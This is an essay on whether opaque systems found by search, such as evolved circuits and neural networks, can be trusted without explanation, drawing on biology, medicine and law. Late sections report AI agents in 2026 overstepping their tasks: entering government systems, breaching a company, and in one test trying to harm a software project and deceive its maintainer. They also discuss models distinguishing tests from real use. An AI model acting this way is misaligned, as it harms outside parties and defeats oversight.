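The people who estimated apartment prices had a formula to look at. Nobody has one for a dog, a liver or a brain, yet people train dogs, transplant livers and trust their own judgment. Defenders of deep learning often compare networks to living things, and they can mean several things by it. Networks and organisms may both come from search rather than design. Both may be too complicated to explain the way engineers explain machines. Or people may already live comfortably with creatures they can't explain, and could live with networks in the same way. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

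### Search and design

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the standard way designers keep complicated circuits manageable. They break the circuit into parts small enough to understand, limit how the parts can affect one another, and then treat each finished group of parts as a single part of something larger. Car makers do much the same, so when a car won't start, a mechanic can test the battery without thinking about the brakes.

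In a search, people choose a score, try many candidates and keep the ones that score well. Evolution works like this, with survival and reproduction in place of a score. Gradient descent is a more directed kind of search. Engineers also search whenever they try something to see if it works. Farmers improved wheat and cattle by selection for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. But a designer can usually explain before the test why she expects her machine to work, while someone who finds a machine by search may know only that it passed.

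### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted to see what a search would build without the designers' restrictions. He let the search configure a 10-by-10-cell corner of a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells and connections software can rearrange. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

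A clock to time the tones would make this easy, but Thompson provided no clock or other timing parts. Each cell responds within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people told him it couldn't be done.

A string of 1,800 bits configured the whole corner of the chip, so there were about 10⁵⁴² possible circuits. The search started with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The best circuit went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by copying and combining strings, favouring high scorers, with an average of 2.7 random changes in each. In earlier attempts, Thompson had scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold. Those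 attempts failed because a slightly better circuit scored no higher.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out 5 volts whatever its input. After 220 generations the best one mostly copied its input, and after about 4,100 the last visible errors had gone. Thompson stopped at 5,000 generations. Each test took five seconds, so the testing took about two weeks in total, during which he worked on something else.

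To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program hold cells at a constant value, one after another, and keep each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding that cell constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

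Designers of digital circuits follow rules that let them treat each cell as a switch that is either on or off, although it is really a small group of transistors whose voltages vary continuously. The search followed no such rules. The blog post *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007) compares the resulting circuit to the networks that control how an organism develops, which are also full of odd feedback loops, sensitive to conditions and unpredictable when someone disconnects a piece.

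### What happened when the conditions changed

Thompson reports in his own paper that the circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range it was exposed to during the search. When he warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output was wrong for a small part of the time. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes from researchers, exaggerates this sensitivity by saying that the circuit worked only at the specific temperatures of the laboratory.

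He also moved the circuit to a different corner of the same chip. Its score fell by about 7 per cent, but another circuit from the final 50 was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations removed the remaining errors. In later tests, the circuit did worse on other chips of the same model.

Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, reported a worse failure with a different circuit. They used a similar search on a modern chip to produce an oscillator, which sends out pulses at a chosen rate. When they loaded it onto three more chips of the same model, two gave no output and the third pulsed at a completely different rate. A simple oscillator they had built by hand worked on all four chips they tried, though differences between the chips made its frequency vary from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent.

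Apart from small rounding differences, a trained network doesn't depend on one chip in this way. But a search keeps whatever scores well, including tricks that work only under the test conditions. For a network, those conditions are its training data. If all the photographs of huskies have snow in them, a network can score well by detecting snow. To get sturdier circuits, Thompson planned to test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and voltages. People who train networks on photographs do something similar when they crop, rotate and darken their examples.

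Later tests showed how most of the circuit worked. While the input is high, every feedback loop settles into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second, with no further detectable activity. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the input falls, the output correctly reflects how long it had been high. Something on the chip must record the time, perhaps a slowly leaking electric charge, but nobody found it. The effect did not appear in a simulation or in a copy built from separate parts. The unconnected cells all lay beside or on the paths of a few signals whose timing was critical, and seemed to adjust those signals' delays.

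The same tests showed that this circuit returns to the same fixed state in every cycle of the tone, so a fault is very unlikely to build up slowly. That had been a serious concern, because a circuit with feedback can behave well for days and then suddenly and permanently change, and a search that tests each candidate for five seconds would not detect it. Engineers could be confident that the circuit was stable without knowing where it stored the time.

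Thompson's experiment proves that a search can produce a working device that its maker doesn't understand. It also supports the conclusion that a network's good results under one set of conditions are weak evidence of how it will perform under others. It can't show that everything found by search is beyond explanation, since people explained most of this circuit.

### Can a biologist fix a radio?

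Some biologists doubt that living things can be explained the way machines can. The essay *The principle of uncertainty in biology* gives three reasons. Organisms grow, mutate and evolve, so a cell measured today will be different tomorrow, especially if the measurement disturbs it. Their parts also behave differently in different contexts. For example, the same genetic switch responds differently when it is elsewhere in the genome or when the cell gets different food. Finally, organisms consist largely of soft materials that change shape. The essay concludes that a full mechanistic explanation may be impossible beyond some level of complexity, and that biologists should accept useful predictions without one. Its main example is AlphaFold, a trained network that, according to the essay, predicts the shapes of proteins with an average accuracy of over 80 per cent.

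Most of these are poor reasons to expect the same of a trained network. Its weights don't change after training, it has no soft parts, and reading a weight doesn't disturb it. Only the point about context applies to networks too, because the effect of one unit depends on what the others are doing.

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik's 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?" is often cited on the same side. He imagined biologists studying a broken transistor radio of about a hundred parts by the methods they use on cells. They buy identical working radios, sort the parts by shape and colour, and then remove parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire leads to a long metal rod, which becomes the Most Important Component. A rival finds that some radios play without the rod but need a different part.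 They argue until someone discovers the switch between FM, which uses the rod, and AM, which doesn't.

In the end they have a catalogue of every part and what happens when it is missing. They can replace a part that has visibly burned out. But if every part is intact and the radio is out of tune, the catalogue won't help, whereas an engineer could fix it with a circuit diagram and a few measurements.

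Lazebnik thought biologists needed an exact, quantitative language like the one engineers use, and he made fun of colleagues who said that cells were too special for it. His essay criticizes biologists' methods and does not conclude that cells are beyond explanation, so people misread it when they cite it as proof that engineering methods can't work on living things.

### Games on a microprocessor

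In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording turned a similar idea into an experiment. They took the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and games consoles, and studied a simulation of it as if it were a brain. For its "behaviours" they used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Because engineers had designed the chip, Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of it would look like and could compare their results with that explanation.

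Neuroscientists learn about brains partly from injuries, so Jonas and Kording disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the games still started. Disabling any of 1,565 made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. No transistor in the chip is specific to Donkey Kong, though a careless researcher could conclude otherwise from the ones that stopped only that game. One game may need an operation that the other two don't use when they start.

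They also compared the activity of individual transistors with the brightness of the last dot on the screen, as neuroscientists compare brain cells with what an animal sees. Some transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, although none is designed to represent it. A method that looks for patterns shared by many transistors did better, picking out the clock signal, which keeps the chip in step, and the signal that switches the memory between reading and writing.

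None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised. An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains an adder made of one-digit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. This explanation lets her predict the effect of one gate failing without simulating the whole chip.

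Critics can fairly reply that a chip is not much like a brain, and that better experiments might have found more. A researcher who chose her own inputs, for example, could have fed the chip pairs of numbers and looked for the adder. But these methods failed on a machine that engineers understand completely, so their failure on a brain or a network is not evidence that it is beyond understanding. The experiment is also a reason not to trust a neat result just because it looks like an explanation. The researchers who swapped Texas for California inside Haiku had better evidence than a match between a unit and a topic, because they changed the model and got the answer they expected.

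Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of check on their own methods. In 2023 a team at DeepMind released Tracr, which turns a short written program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers can then test whether a method recovers the program. A method that works on such a network may still fail on a trained one, whose weights may be much less tidy, but a method that fails on it is probably not ready for anything harder.

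### Order without a designer

Organisms are also far more orderly than a product of blind search might be. Nobody planned the trillions of cells in an animal, yet they are organized into bones, muscles, a gut and a heart rather than an impenetrable tangle.

People worked out what many of these do without having any design documents. In 1628 the physician William Harvey argued, partly by arithmetic, that blood must circulate. In modern figures, a resting heart pumps about 70 millilitres a beat and beats about 70 times a minute, so it pumps 4.9 litres a minute, and the whole body holds only about 5 litres. The same blood must keep coming back, because the liver could not make new blood from food that fast, as followers of the ancient doctor Galen believed it did.

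Living things also show order at a much smaller scale. In bacteria, proteins switch genes on and off, and some of those genes make proteins that switch other genes. In 2002 Uri Alon and his colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel examined a map of this network in *E. coli*, with 424 groups of genes and 519 links. One small circuit, the feed-forward loop, occurred 40 times, compared with about 7 in random networks with the same number of links at each point.

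In a feed-forward loop, X switches on Y, and X and Y together switch on Z. In the commonest version, Z needs both. When a signal activates X, the cell starts to make Y, whose level rises as

Y(t) = Y_max × (1 − e^(−at)),

where a is the rate at which the cell loses Y. Z starts only when Y reaches some threshold K, which takes a time of

t = (1/a) × ln(Y_max / (Y_max − K)).

If the threshold is half the maximum and a is 0.035 per minute, the delay is ln 2 / 0.035, or about 20 minutes. A signal that ends sooner never switches on Z. When a longer signal ends, X stops working and Z stops at once, because it needs both X and Y. In 2003 Alon's group measured a delay of about this length in the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose, with almost none when the signal stopped. Someone who understands this loop can make a good first guess about what it does wherever else it occurs.

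Alon and Nadav Kashtan then asked why evolution should produce separate, reusable parts at all, since simulated evolution usually doesn't. In 2005 they reported evolving simulated logic circuits with four inputs, a, b, c and d. One goal was to output 1 if a differs from b *and* c differs from d. When this goal stayed the same, they got circuits that worked but were tangled. In other runs, they switched every 20 generations between this goal and a second one, which had "or" in place of "and". These runs produced circuits with one part that compared a with b, another that compared c with d, and a third that combined the results. After each switch only the third part had to change, and the circuits adapted within a few generations.

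Modularity, the division of a system into parts that work nearly independently, therefore came from the way the goals changed. It did not appear when the new goals had no parts in common with the old ones. When Kashtan and Alon returned to a constant goal, the circuits gradually lost their modularity.

This gives some reason to hope that networks could be more orderly than they are now. A language model has a single objective, but its training texts require the same skills in many combinations. Haiku's unit for adding 6 and 9, for example, was also useful in journal citations. Nobody yet knows whether this is enough like switching goals to produce clear parts. The simulated circuits had only four inputs, so the result may not apply to networks with billions of weights.

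Biology also shows that a system can be partly orderly and still hard to control. Doctors know what the heart does and how many drugs attach to their targets, yet roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. *The principle of uncertainty in biology* gives a harder case, the gut microbiome, in which microbes constantly exchange genes with one another and chemicals with their host. This evidence suggests that we understand living things well at some scales and poorly at others. It doesn't support a general rule that nobody can explain what evolution or training has produced.

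### Brains, markets and crystals

In *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball calls networks emergent orders, meaning organised systems that arise without a central organiser. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who applied it to markets, and also counts brains, evolution and crystals as examples. Ball thinks such systems are almost always inscrutable because they settle on what works by gradual trial, without a coherent plan. He was responding to American senators who had suggested that the opacity of some AI systems may be unacceptable where the law requires people to understand an automated system. He says rules that demand perfect explanations of networks are unlikely to age well.

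His own examples weaken the argument. Crystals are well understood. Salt forms cubes because its sodium and chlorine atoms stack in a cubic pattern, without anyone planning it. Markets are harder to understand, but an economist can be fairly confident that capping rents well below the market level will lead to a shortage of flats, even though she can't trace every decision that tenants and landlords will make. An emergent order can therefore still have simple, reliable regularities. Researchers have to look inside networks to find out whether networks have them too.

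Ball also relies on Wolfram's unproved claim that trained networks use computations whose results can only be found by running every step. And people choose a network's architecture, training examples and objective, which no one does for a market.

His practical conclusion is more modest than his theory and easier to accept. He thinks careful engineering could make networks fairly predictable, perhaps even very predictable, but never perfectly predictable. A regulator who agreed could stop asking for complete explanations and still ask for evidence of how often and when a system fails. The senators' list of possible requirements included testing and evaluation as well as explainability.

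### Living with animals

A rider can often tell when a horse is about to bolt, even though she can't explain how its brain works. She has several advantages that a person using a language model lacks.

People have lived with horses for more than 4,000 years and with dogs for much longer, and have bred both to be easier to live with. Horses and people are both mammals and show fear and pain in similar ways, which helps a rider interpret a horse that lays back its ears. A language model's fluent sentences can lead people to interpret it in the same way, but it learned them by imitation. Haiku, for example, described the school method of addition while adding in a different way.

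Animals also have limited strength, and each can be in only one place at a time. A fence will hold most horses, and a dog can bite only the people near it. Dogs also fail independently. Suppose each of 10,000 dogs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running into the road on a given day. About ten will do so, and it is practically impossible that a thousand will. But if 10,000 cars use copies of the same network and it misreads a certain road sign, they will all misread it. Breeders also need years to change a breed noticeably, whereas a company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, so what users have learned about the chatbot's behavior may no longer hold.

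Networks are in some ways easier to study than living things. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and biologists published a map of its wiring in 1986, but they still can't predict its behaviour from the map, partly because it doesn't give the strength of each connection. The owner of a network has all its connection strengths, called weights. She can also make a thousand identical copies, test them on inputs that differ by one word, and restore the original afterwards. A trainer who frightens a horse to see how it reacts can't undo the fright before the next test. Experiments on a network are useful even to someone who never understands it and only wants to know when it fails.

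The animal comparison refutes the claim that nobody should rely on something she can't explain, but it doesn't support trusting networks as people trust horses, because that trust comes from long experience of horses in particular. English law also treats commonly domesticated species differently from others. Under the Animals Act 1971, someone who keeps an animal of a dangerous species has to pay for the harm it does, however careful she was. A species counts as dangerous only if it is not commonly domesticated in the British Isles and its adults are likely to do severe damage. A horse can easily kill someone, but because horses are commonly domesticated there, a horse's keeper faces a more lenient rule than a leopard's.

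## The argument for accepting systems that nobody can explain

People trust horses because they have lived with them for thousands of years. Nobody can have that kind of experience with a new machine, but it can be tested, and many people think good test results are reason enough to use it even if nobody can explain how it works.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found deep learning, put this view as a question on Twitter on 20 February 2020. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* recounts that he asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90 per cent of its patients but can't explain how it works, and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. He asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

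The AI would cure ten more patients in every hundred, so a ban looks hard to defend. (Someone could also prefer the human surgeon for herself and still oppose a ban.) But the argument needs more than two percentages. It has four premises:

1. The AI surgeon will do as well in use as it did in tests.
2. There is a limit to how much harm its failures can do.
3. The alternatives are worse.
4. An explanation has no further value that outweighs the extra cures.

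Hinton assumes the cure rates in his example. A real hospital would have only test results, and would have to find out whether those rates are true.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London gave a well-known defence of relying on tests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, and have prescribed lithium for decades to steady patients' moods, although its mechanism is still uncertain. *Data over dialogue* (2025), which summarises the debate, quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol making the same point: "We already accept black boxes in medicine."

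A trial can show that a treatment works without showing why. Suppose a hospital assigns 400 patients to the two surgeons at random, 200 to each, and the AI cures 180 while the person cures 160. Luck alone would typically move the difference between the two cure rates by

√(0.9 × 0.1/200 + 0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The actual difference is 10 points, nearly three times as much, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

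London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many expected to protect them, and they developed the disease more often than those who didn't take it. London concludes that when medical theory is this incomplete, careful testing deserves more trust than a good explanation. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some other benefit.

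Weinberger (2023) argues in *A Plea for Inexplicability* that people who complain "We don't know how it works" overlook the most important part, which is that it works. In his view, a network's success can show that it reflects something true about the world that is too complex to explain. This is sometimes right, but a network can also succeed in a trial by using a pattern that exists only in the test data, such as a label that one hospital prints on its X-rays, and it may then fail under other conditions.

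*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the comparison with medicines misguided, because different medical tools require different levels of understanding and researchers should keep trying to find out why treatments work. Aspirin supports the second point. In 1971 John Vane showed that it stops the body from making certain chemicals, which helped explain why small doses also prevent blood clots.

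The comparison also has a weakness, because a company can change a network after the trial has ended, whereas a tablet of aspirin contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial. London's proposals allow for this. He wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks it was tested on, much as a medicine has a list of approved uses. He also wants trials that compare each system with ordinary care, and further checks as conditions in the clinic change. On his view, the pneumonia model that rated asthma as low risk was right about patients who received the usual care, but using it to decide who should get that care would have been a mistake.

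### From the trial to the hospital

Test results can fail to carry over for ordinary reasons. Google built a deep learning system that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and in earlier tests it had done about as well as specialists. In 2020 Emma Beede and her colleagues at the company reported that when nurses used it in clinics in Thailand, it rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 photographs as too poor to assess, often because the rooms were badly lit. This failure was fairly safe, since the nurses knew at once that they had no result, but the earlier accuracy figures did not show that it would happen.

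Hinton made a similar mistake about jobs in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The Decoder reports that he now thinks he focused too narrowly on image analysis, which is only part of a radiologist's work, and that AI is making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them.

In her reply to Hinton's question, the researcher Kate Crawford raised another difficulty by asking which patients make up the 10 per cent the AI surgeon fails to cure. If its training data came mostly from white men, it might do consistently worse for women and black people, and the average cure rate would not show this.

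Suppose the AI cures 95 per cent of patients with typical tumours and 45 per cent of those with unusual ones, and that one patient in ten in the trial had an unusual tumour. Its cure rate in the trial is then

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90.

At a specialist hospital where half the tumours are unusual, the same system would cure only 70 per cent. If human surgeons cure 80 per cent of both kinds, the AI is the worse choice for any hospital where more than 30 per cent of tumours are unusual. A hospital like the one in the trial could do better than with either alone by sending typical tumours to the AI and unusual ones to human surgeons, for a cure rate of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.935.

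*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* recommends dividing patients in this way. The Spanish-language article *Una dicotomía engañosa y una paradoja ética* calls Hinton's choice a misleading dichotomy, and charts how the better choice of surgeon could depend on how complex the cancer is and how typical the patient is. This method requires recording enough about each patient to see where the AI fails, but not explaining how the AI works. It may be easier to see where an AI fails than where people do. A surgical team that performs 50 operations a year has about 10 failures to examine, whereas an AI surgeon that performs 10,000 has about 1,000, all from the same surgeon.

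Tests are less useful if a system behaves differently during testing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have given the same misleading result. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, and others later found the code responsible.

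Engineers at Volkswagen wrote those instructions deliberately. Training could produce a similar difference without anyone intending it, if good behaviour is rewarded only in situations that resemble tests. Language models can already tell tests from real use fairly well. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models records of both. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. This does not show that models behave worse outside tests. But a tester can no longer assume that tests and real use look the same to a system, and she can't search a network's weights for the instructions responsible, as the researchers searched Volkswagen's code.

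### One flaw in every copy

Even if the 90 per cent cure rate is accurate, we can't tell from it whether the failures will come one at a time or all at once. Human surgeons make different mistakes on different days, but every copy of the AI surgeon has the same weights and therefore the same flaws.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some shared flaw will defeat every copy, so that none of its patients recovers. The expected cure rate is then

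0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.891.

This is still well above 80 per cent. The AI's expected rate would fall below the human rate only if the chance of a shared flaw exceeded one in nine. A patient who cares only about her own chances should still choose the AI.

The AI could fail for all patients at once, whereas the human surgeons' failures are independent. Among 10,000 patients, the surgeons would cure about 8,000, and chance would typically move that number by only 40. The AI would cure 8,910 on average, but the actual result would be either about 9,000 cures or none. If there were none, a country that had expected around 1,000 failures would have to cope with 10,000.

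Someone who counts only expected cures will say this doesn't matter, because 910 more people recover on average and each counts as much as anyone else. That is a serious argument, and it would be wrong to give up so many cures merely because a disaster would make the news. But 10,000 failures at once may do more harm than the same number spread over many years. Other hospitals could not treat all the patients again, and if the country had stopped training surgeons, nobody would be ready to take over.

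Medicines carry the same risk, since every packet contains the same drug. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in many countries gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects. Regulators responded by demanding much stricter tests. So the history of medicine doesn't show that people can safely ignore shared flaws.

The damage a shared flaw does depends largely on how soon someone notices it. If an AI surgeon normally fails one patient in ten, the chance that it will fail any given five patients in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. A hospital could therefore stop using it after five consecutive failures and rarely do so by mistake. This works if patients die on the operating table, but doctors often need years to find out whether they have cured a cancer. If the flaw became visible only after two years, and copies of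 the AI together performed 10,000 operations a year, they would have operated on 20,000 people by then.

The test results do not establish the figure of 1 per cent, either. Ten thousand successful operations are good evidence about the ordinary failure rate, but poor evidence about a flaw that appears only after a software update or with a new type of scanner, because none of the operations took place under those conditions.

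### Agents that went beyond their tasks

Hinton's surgeon can harm only its patients, but an AI agent with internet access can harm people who never agreed to use it and don't know it exists.

Several agents went beyond their tasks in this way in 2026. One OpenAI agent's task was to research public spending on health. According to the Australian prime minister, on 18 June it gained access to a government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and then to three more government systems. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests* adds that the site holds combined statistics and is separate from individual claims records. Australian authorities criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to tell them.

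In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* treats the breach as the start of a run of such incidents becoming public. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) also mentions an agent that altered another organisation's database.

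The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it tested agents from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions, all involving real outside systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). UA.News puts the number of affected runs at 10 out of 122, or about 8 per cent. In the worst cases, an agent tried to harm a public software project and deceive its maintainer.

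These results don't mean that 8 per cent of ordinary tasks will go wrong in this way. The tests were permissive, and the institute judged that its setup had made some goals difficult or impossible for an agent to reach. Some agents that met an obstacle then looked for a way round it outside their limits. That pattern makes the incidents partly predictable. Nobody foresaw which outside system an agent would enter, but someone who gives an agent a hard goal, broad access and little supervision can expect more trouble than someone who asks it a question. But she can't easily work out beforehand how much harm the agent could do.

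In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. It also paused the training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training has since resumed with the models cut off from the internet, and that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The improvements Bloomberg lists are mostly in professional work and efficiency, so they are little evidence about whether the new model stays within its limits.

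The decision shows that tests of a model's behaviour can be enough for a company to reject it as unpredictable, even if the company can't explain the model. It also shows that makers sometimes give up some power, or at least delay it, for predictability. But OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results itself, and the people whose systems its agents had entered had no say in either.

### Are people any easier to explain?

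The premise that the alternatives are worse also applies to explanation, since the human surgeon may be no easier to understand than the system. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton points out that people can recognise a handwritten number without being able to say how. Similarly, a surgeon who explains why she cut where she did is reporting what she now believes her reasons were.

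In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) respond partly to a House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. No judge or doctor meets that standard if a full explanation has to describe what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues cite research in which prejudicial publicity affected judges about as much as jurors, although the great majority of both try hard to be impartial. They add that a judge who has already decided what outcome is fair may search for a precedent to justify it.

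*On the Opaque Nature of Intelligence and the Pursuit of Explainable AI* (Thomson, van Stein and colleagues, 2023) reviews ways of finding out how someone reached a decision. People who explain themselves afterwards tend to invent reasons. People who think aloud leave things out, because they can't talk as fast as they think. Cameras that track someone's gaze can miss what she is attending to. Recordings of brain activity show only fragments of the process.

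Zerilli and colleagues still want AI decisions to be explained, but in the way people explain their actions to one another, by citing the considerations that mattered and leaving out the machinery. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and aims. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason is enough to explain her choice without an account of her neurons. Similarly, a driver who wants to know why an insurer's program rates her as a high risk might only need to know that the main factors were her age and how often she drives at night.

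In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill objects that AI may be opaque in a different way from people, even if it isn't more opaque overall. Nobody can inspect a surgeon's brain, but her colleagues know that surgeons do worse when they are exhausted or in a hurry. They don't have similar knowledge about a network that can add 50-digit numbers but fail on a sum with four digits.

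The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for machines and people. Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 and killed 189 people. An automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply wouldn't have helped them. People can examine and change a machine's design in ways that they can't with a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people are more responsible for a machine's design, and should normally hold it to a higher standard.

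They also doubt that a network's behaviour can always be explained in terms of beliefs and aims. A network might classify a photograph by a complicated combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing people have a word for. A second program could produce a readable approximation, but nobody could be sure that it matched what the network did.

The Boeing system was a written program, so it is better evidence about machines in general than about networks. Even so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Zerilli and colleagues agree that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably achievable. If researchers can find out more about a network than about a surgeon, they have a reason to do so. But that doesn't justify preferring the surgeon when they can't, or banning a system just because it fails a test that every person would fail too.

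Most people apply a double standard. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes research in which people demanded less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. The researchers suggest that people wrongly believe they understand how others decide, and that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter rules could harm society. The Psychologist responds that this argument depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone would have to show for each use, such as hiring or sentencing.

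The benefit of using the AI also depends on whom it would replace. Suppose two surgical teams see equal numbers of patients, and one cures 92 per cent while the other cures 68 per cent, giving the same 80 per cent average as in Hinton's example. The AI would do much better than the second team but slightly worse than the first, so a hospital should find out which team it would be replacing.

### What else an explanation is for

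Someone who has just recovered from cancer may not care how her surgeon worked. An explanation matters more to a person who wants to challenge a decision, such as a prisoner whom a parole board has refused to release. She needs to know whether the board used a wrong date of birth, relied on something irrelevant or applied a rule she thinks is unfair. Without reasons, she can't make any of these objections.

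A common remedy is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what change to the input would have changed the result. For example, the three-number spam filter sends a stranger's message with two uses of "free" to the spam folder, but would have delivered it if the word had occurred once or the sender had been in the address book. A computer can find counterfactuals for a network by changing the input and running the network again, even if nobody understands the weights. But Thomson and colleagues point out that one decision can have several conflicting counterfactuals, with no rule for choosing between them. A counterfactual also cannot show that the decision was fair. A prisoner who learns that she would have got parole if she lived elsewhere knows what to object to, but she still needs someone with the power to change the result.

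Patients also want reasons before they decide on treatment. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, accept that doctors will normally have a duty to follow AI if it becomes more accurate than they are, but worry that patients will then be less able to take part in decisions about their own treatment. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) agrees with London that opacity is nothing new if only medical results matter, but argues that doctors also owe patients answers to their questions. A pianist with a tumour in her arm might want to know whether the system's recommendation to operate takes into account how well she will be able to use her hand, or only her chance of survival.

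Some of this is possible without an explanation of the network. A doctor could give the pianist the survival rate and the risk of nerve damage for each treatment, and let her choose. But the doctor can't tell her why the system's prediction for her differs from the average, and in a difficult case that may be what the patient most wants to know.

Explanation can also affect results. Some philosophers have turned London's phrase "lethal prejudice" against him, arguing that a more accurate system can help patients less if doctors don't know what to make of it. Suppose a black box is right 90 per cent of the time, but doctors ignore it in three cases out of ten and are then right only 70 per cent of the time. Their combined accuracy is 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.84. If they ignored a readable system that was right 87 per cent of the time in only one case out of 20, they would reach 0.95 × 0.87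 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.86. These numbers are invented, and real ones could favour the black box. The people who estimated apartment prices got worse at spotting large mistakes when they could see the model's weights. A trial should therefore measure how patients fare when doctors use the system, as well as how often the system is right.

Accountability is a further reason to want explanations. In ITPro's article the security executive Evgeny Zaretskov says that an organisation remains accountable for an AI agent because it chose the agent and decided how much authority to give it. That settles who should answer for the agent, but the rules on who pays can still lead people to trust a system too much. *Explainability matters* (2025) studies a doctor who consults an opaque system. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the doctor disagrees with the system. If she overrides it and it was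 right, she pays the full damages, L. If she follows it and it was wrong, she pays only a share s, because the manufacturer pays the rest. If the system is right with probability p, she can expect to pay (1 − p)sL if she follows it and pL if she overrides it. Following is therefore cheaper for her whenever

p > s/(1 + s).

If she would pay all the damages either way, she should follow the system only when it is more likely than not to be right. If the manufacturer would pay three-quarters, s is 0.25, and it is cheaper for her to follow the system even when it has only a 21 per cent chance of being right.

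*Explainability matters* notes that regulators would probably not certify a system with such low accuracy. But a system that is right 90 per cent of the time could still be wrong in most of the cases where an experienced doctor disagrees with it. An explanation might show her which of them is wrong. A rule that doesn't penalise her for reasonable disagreement would also help, and it wouldn't require anyone to understand the network.

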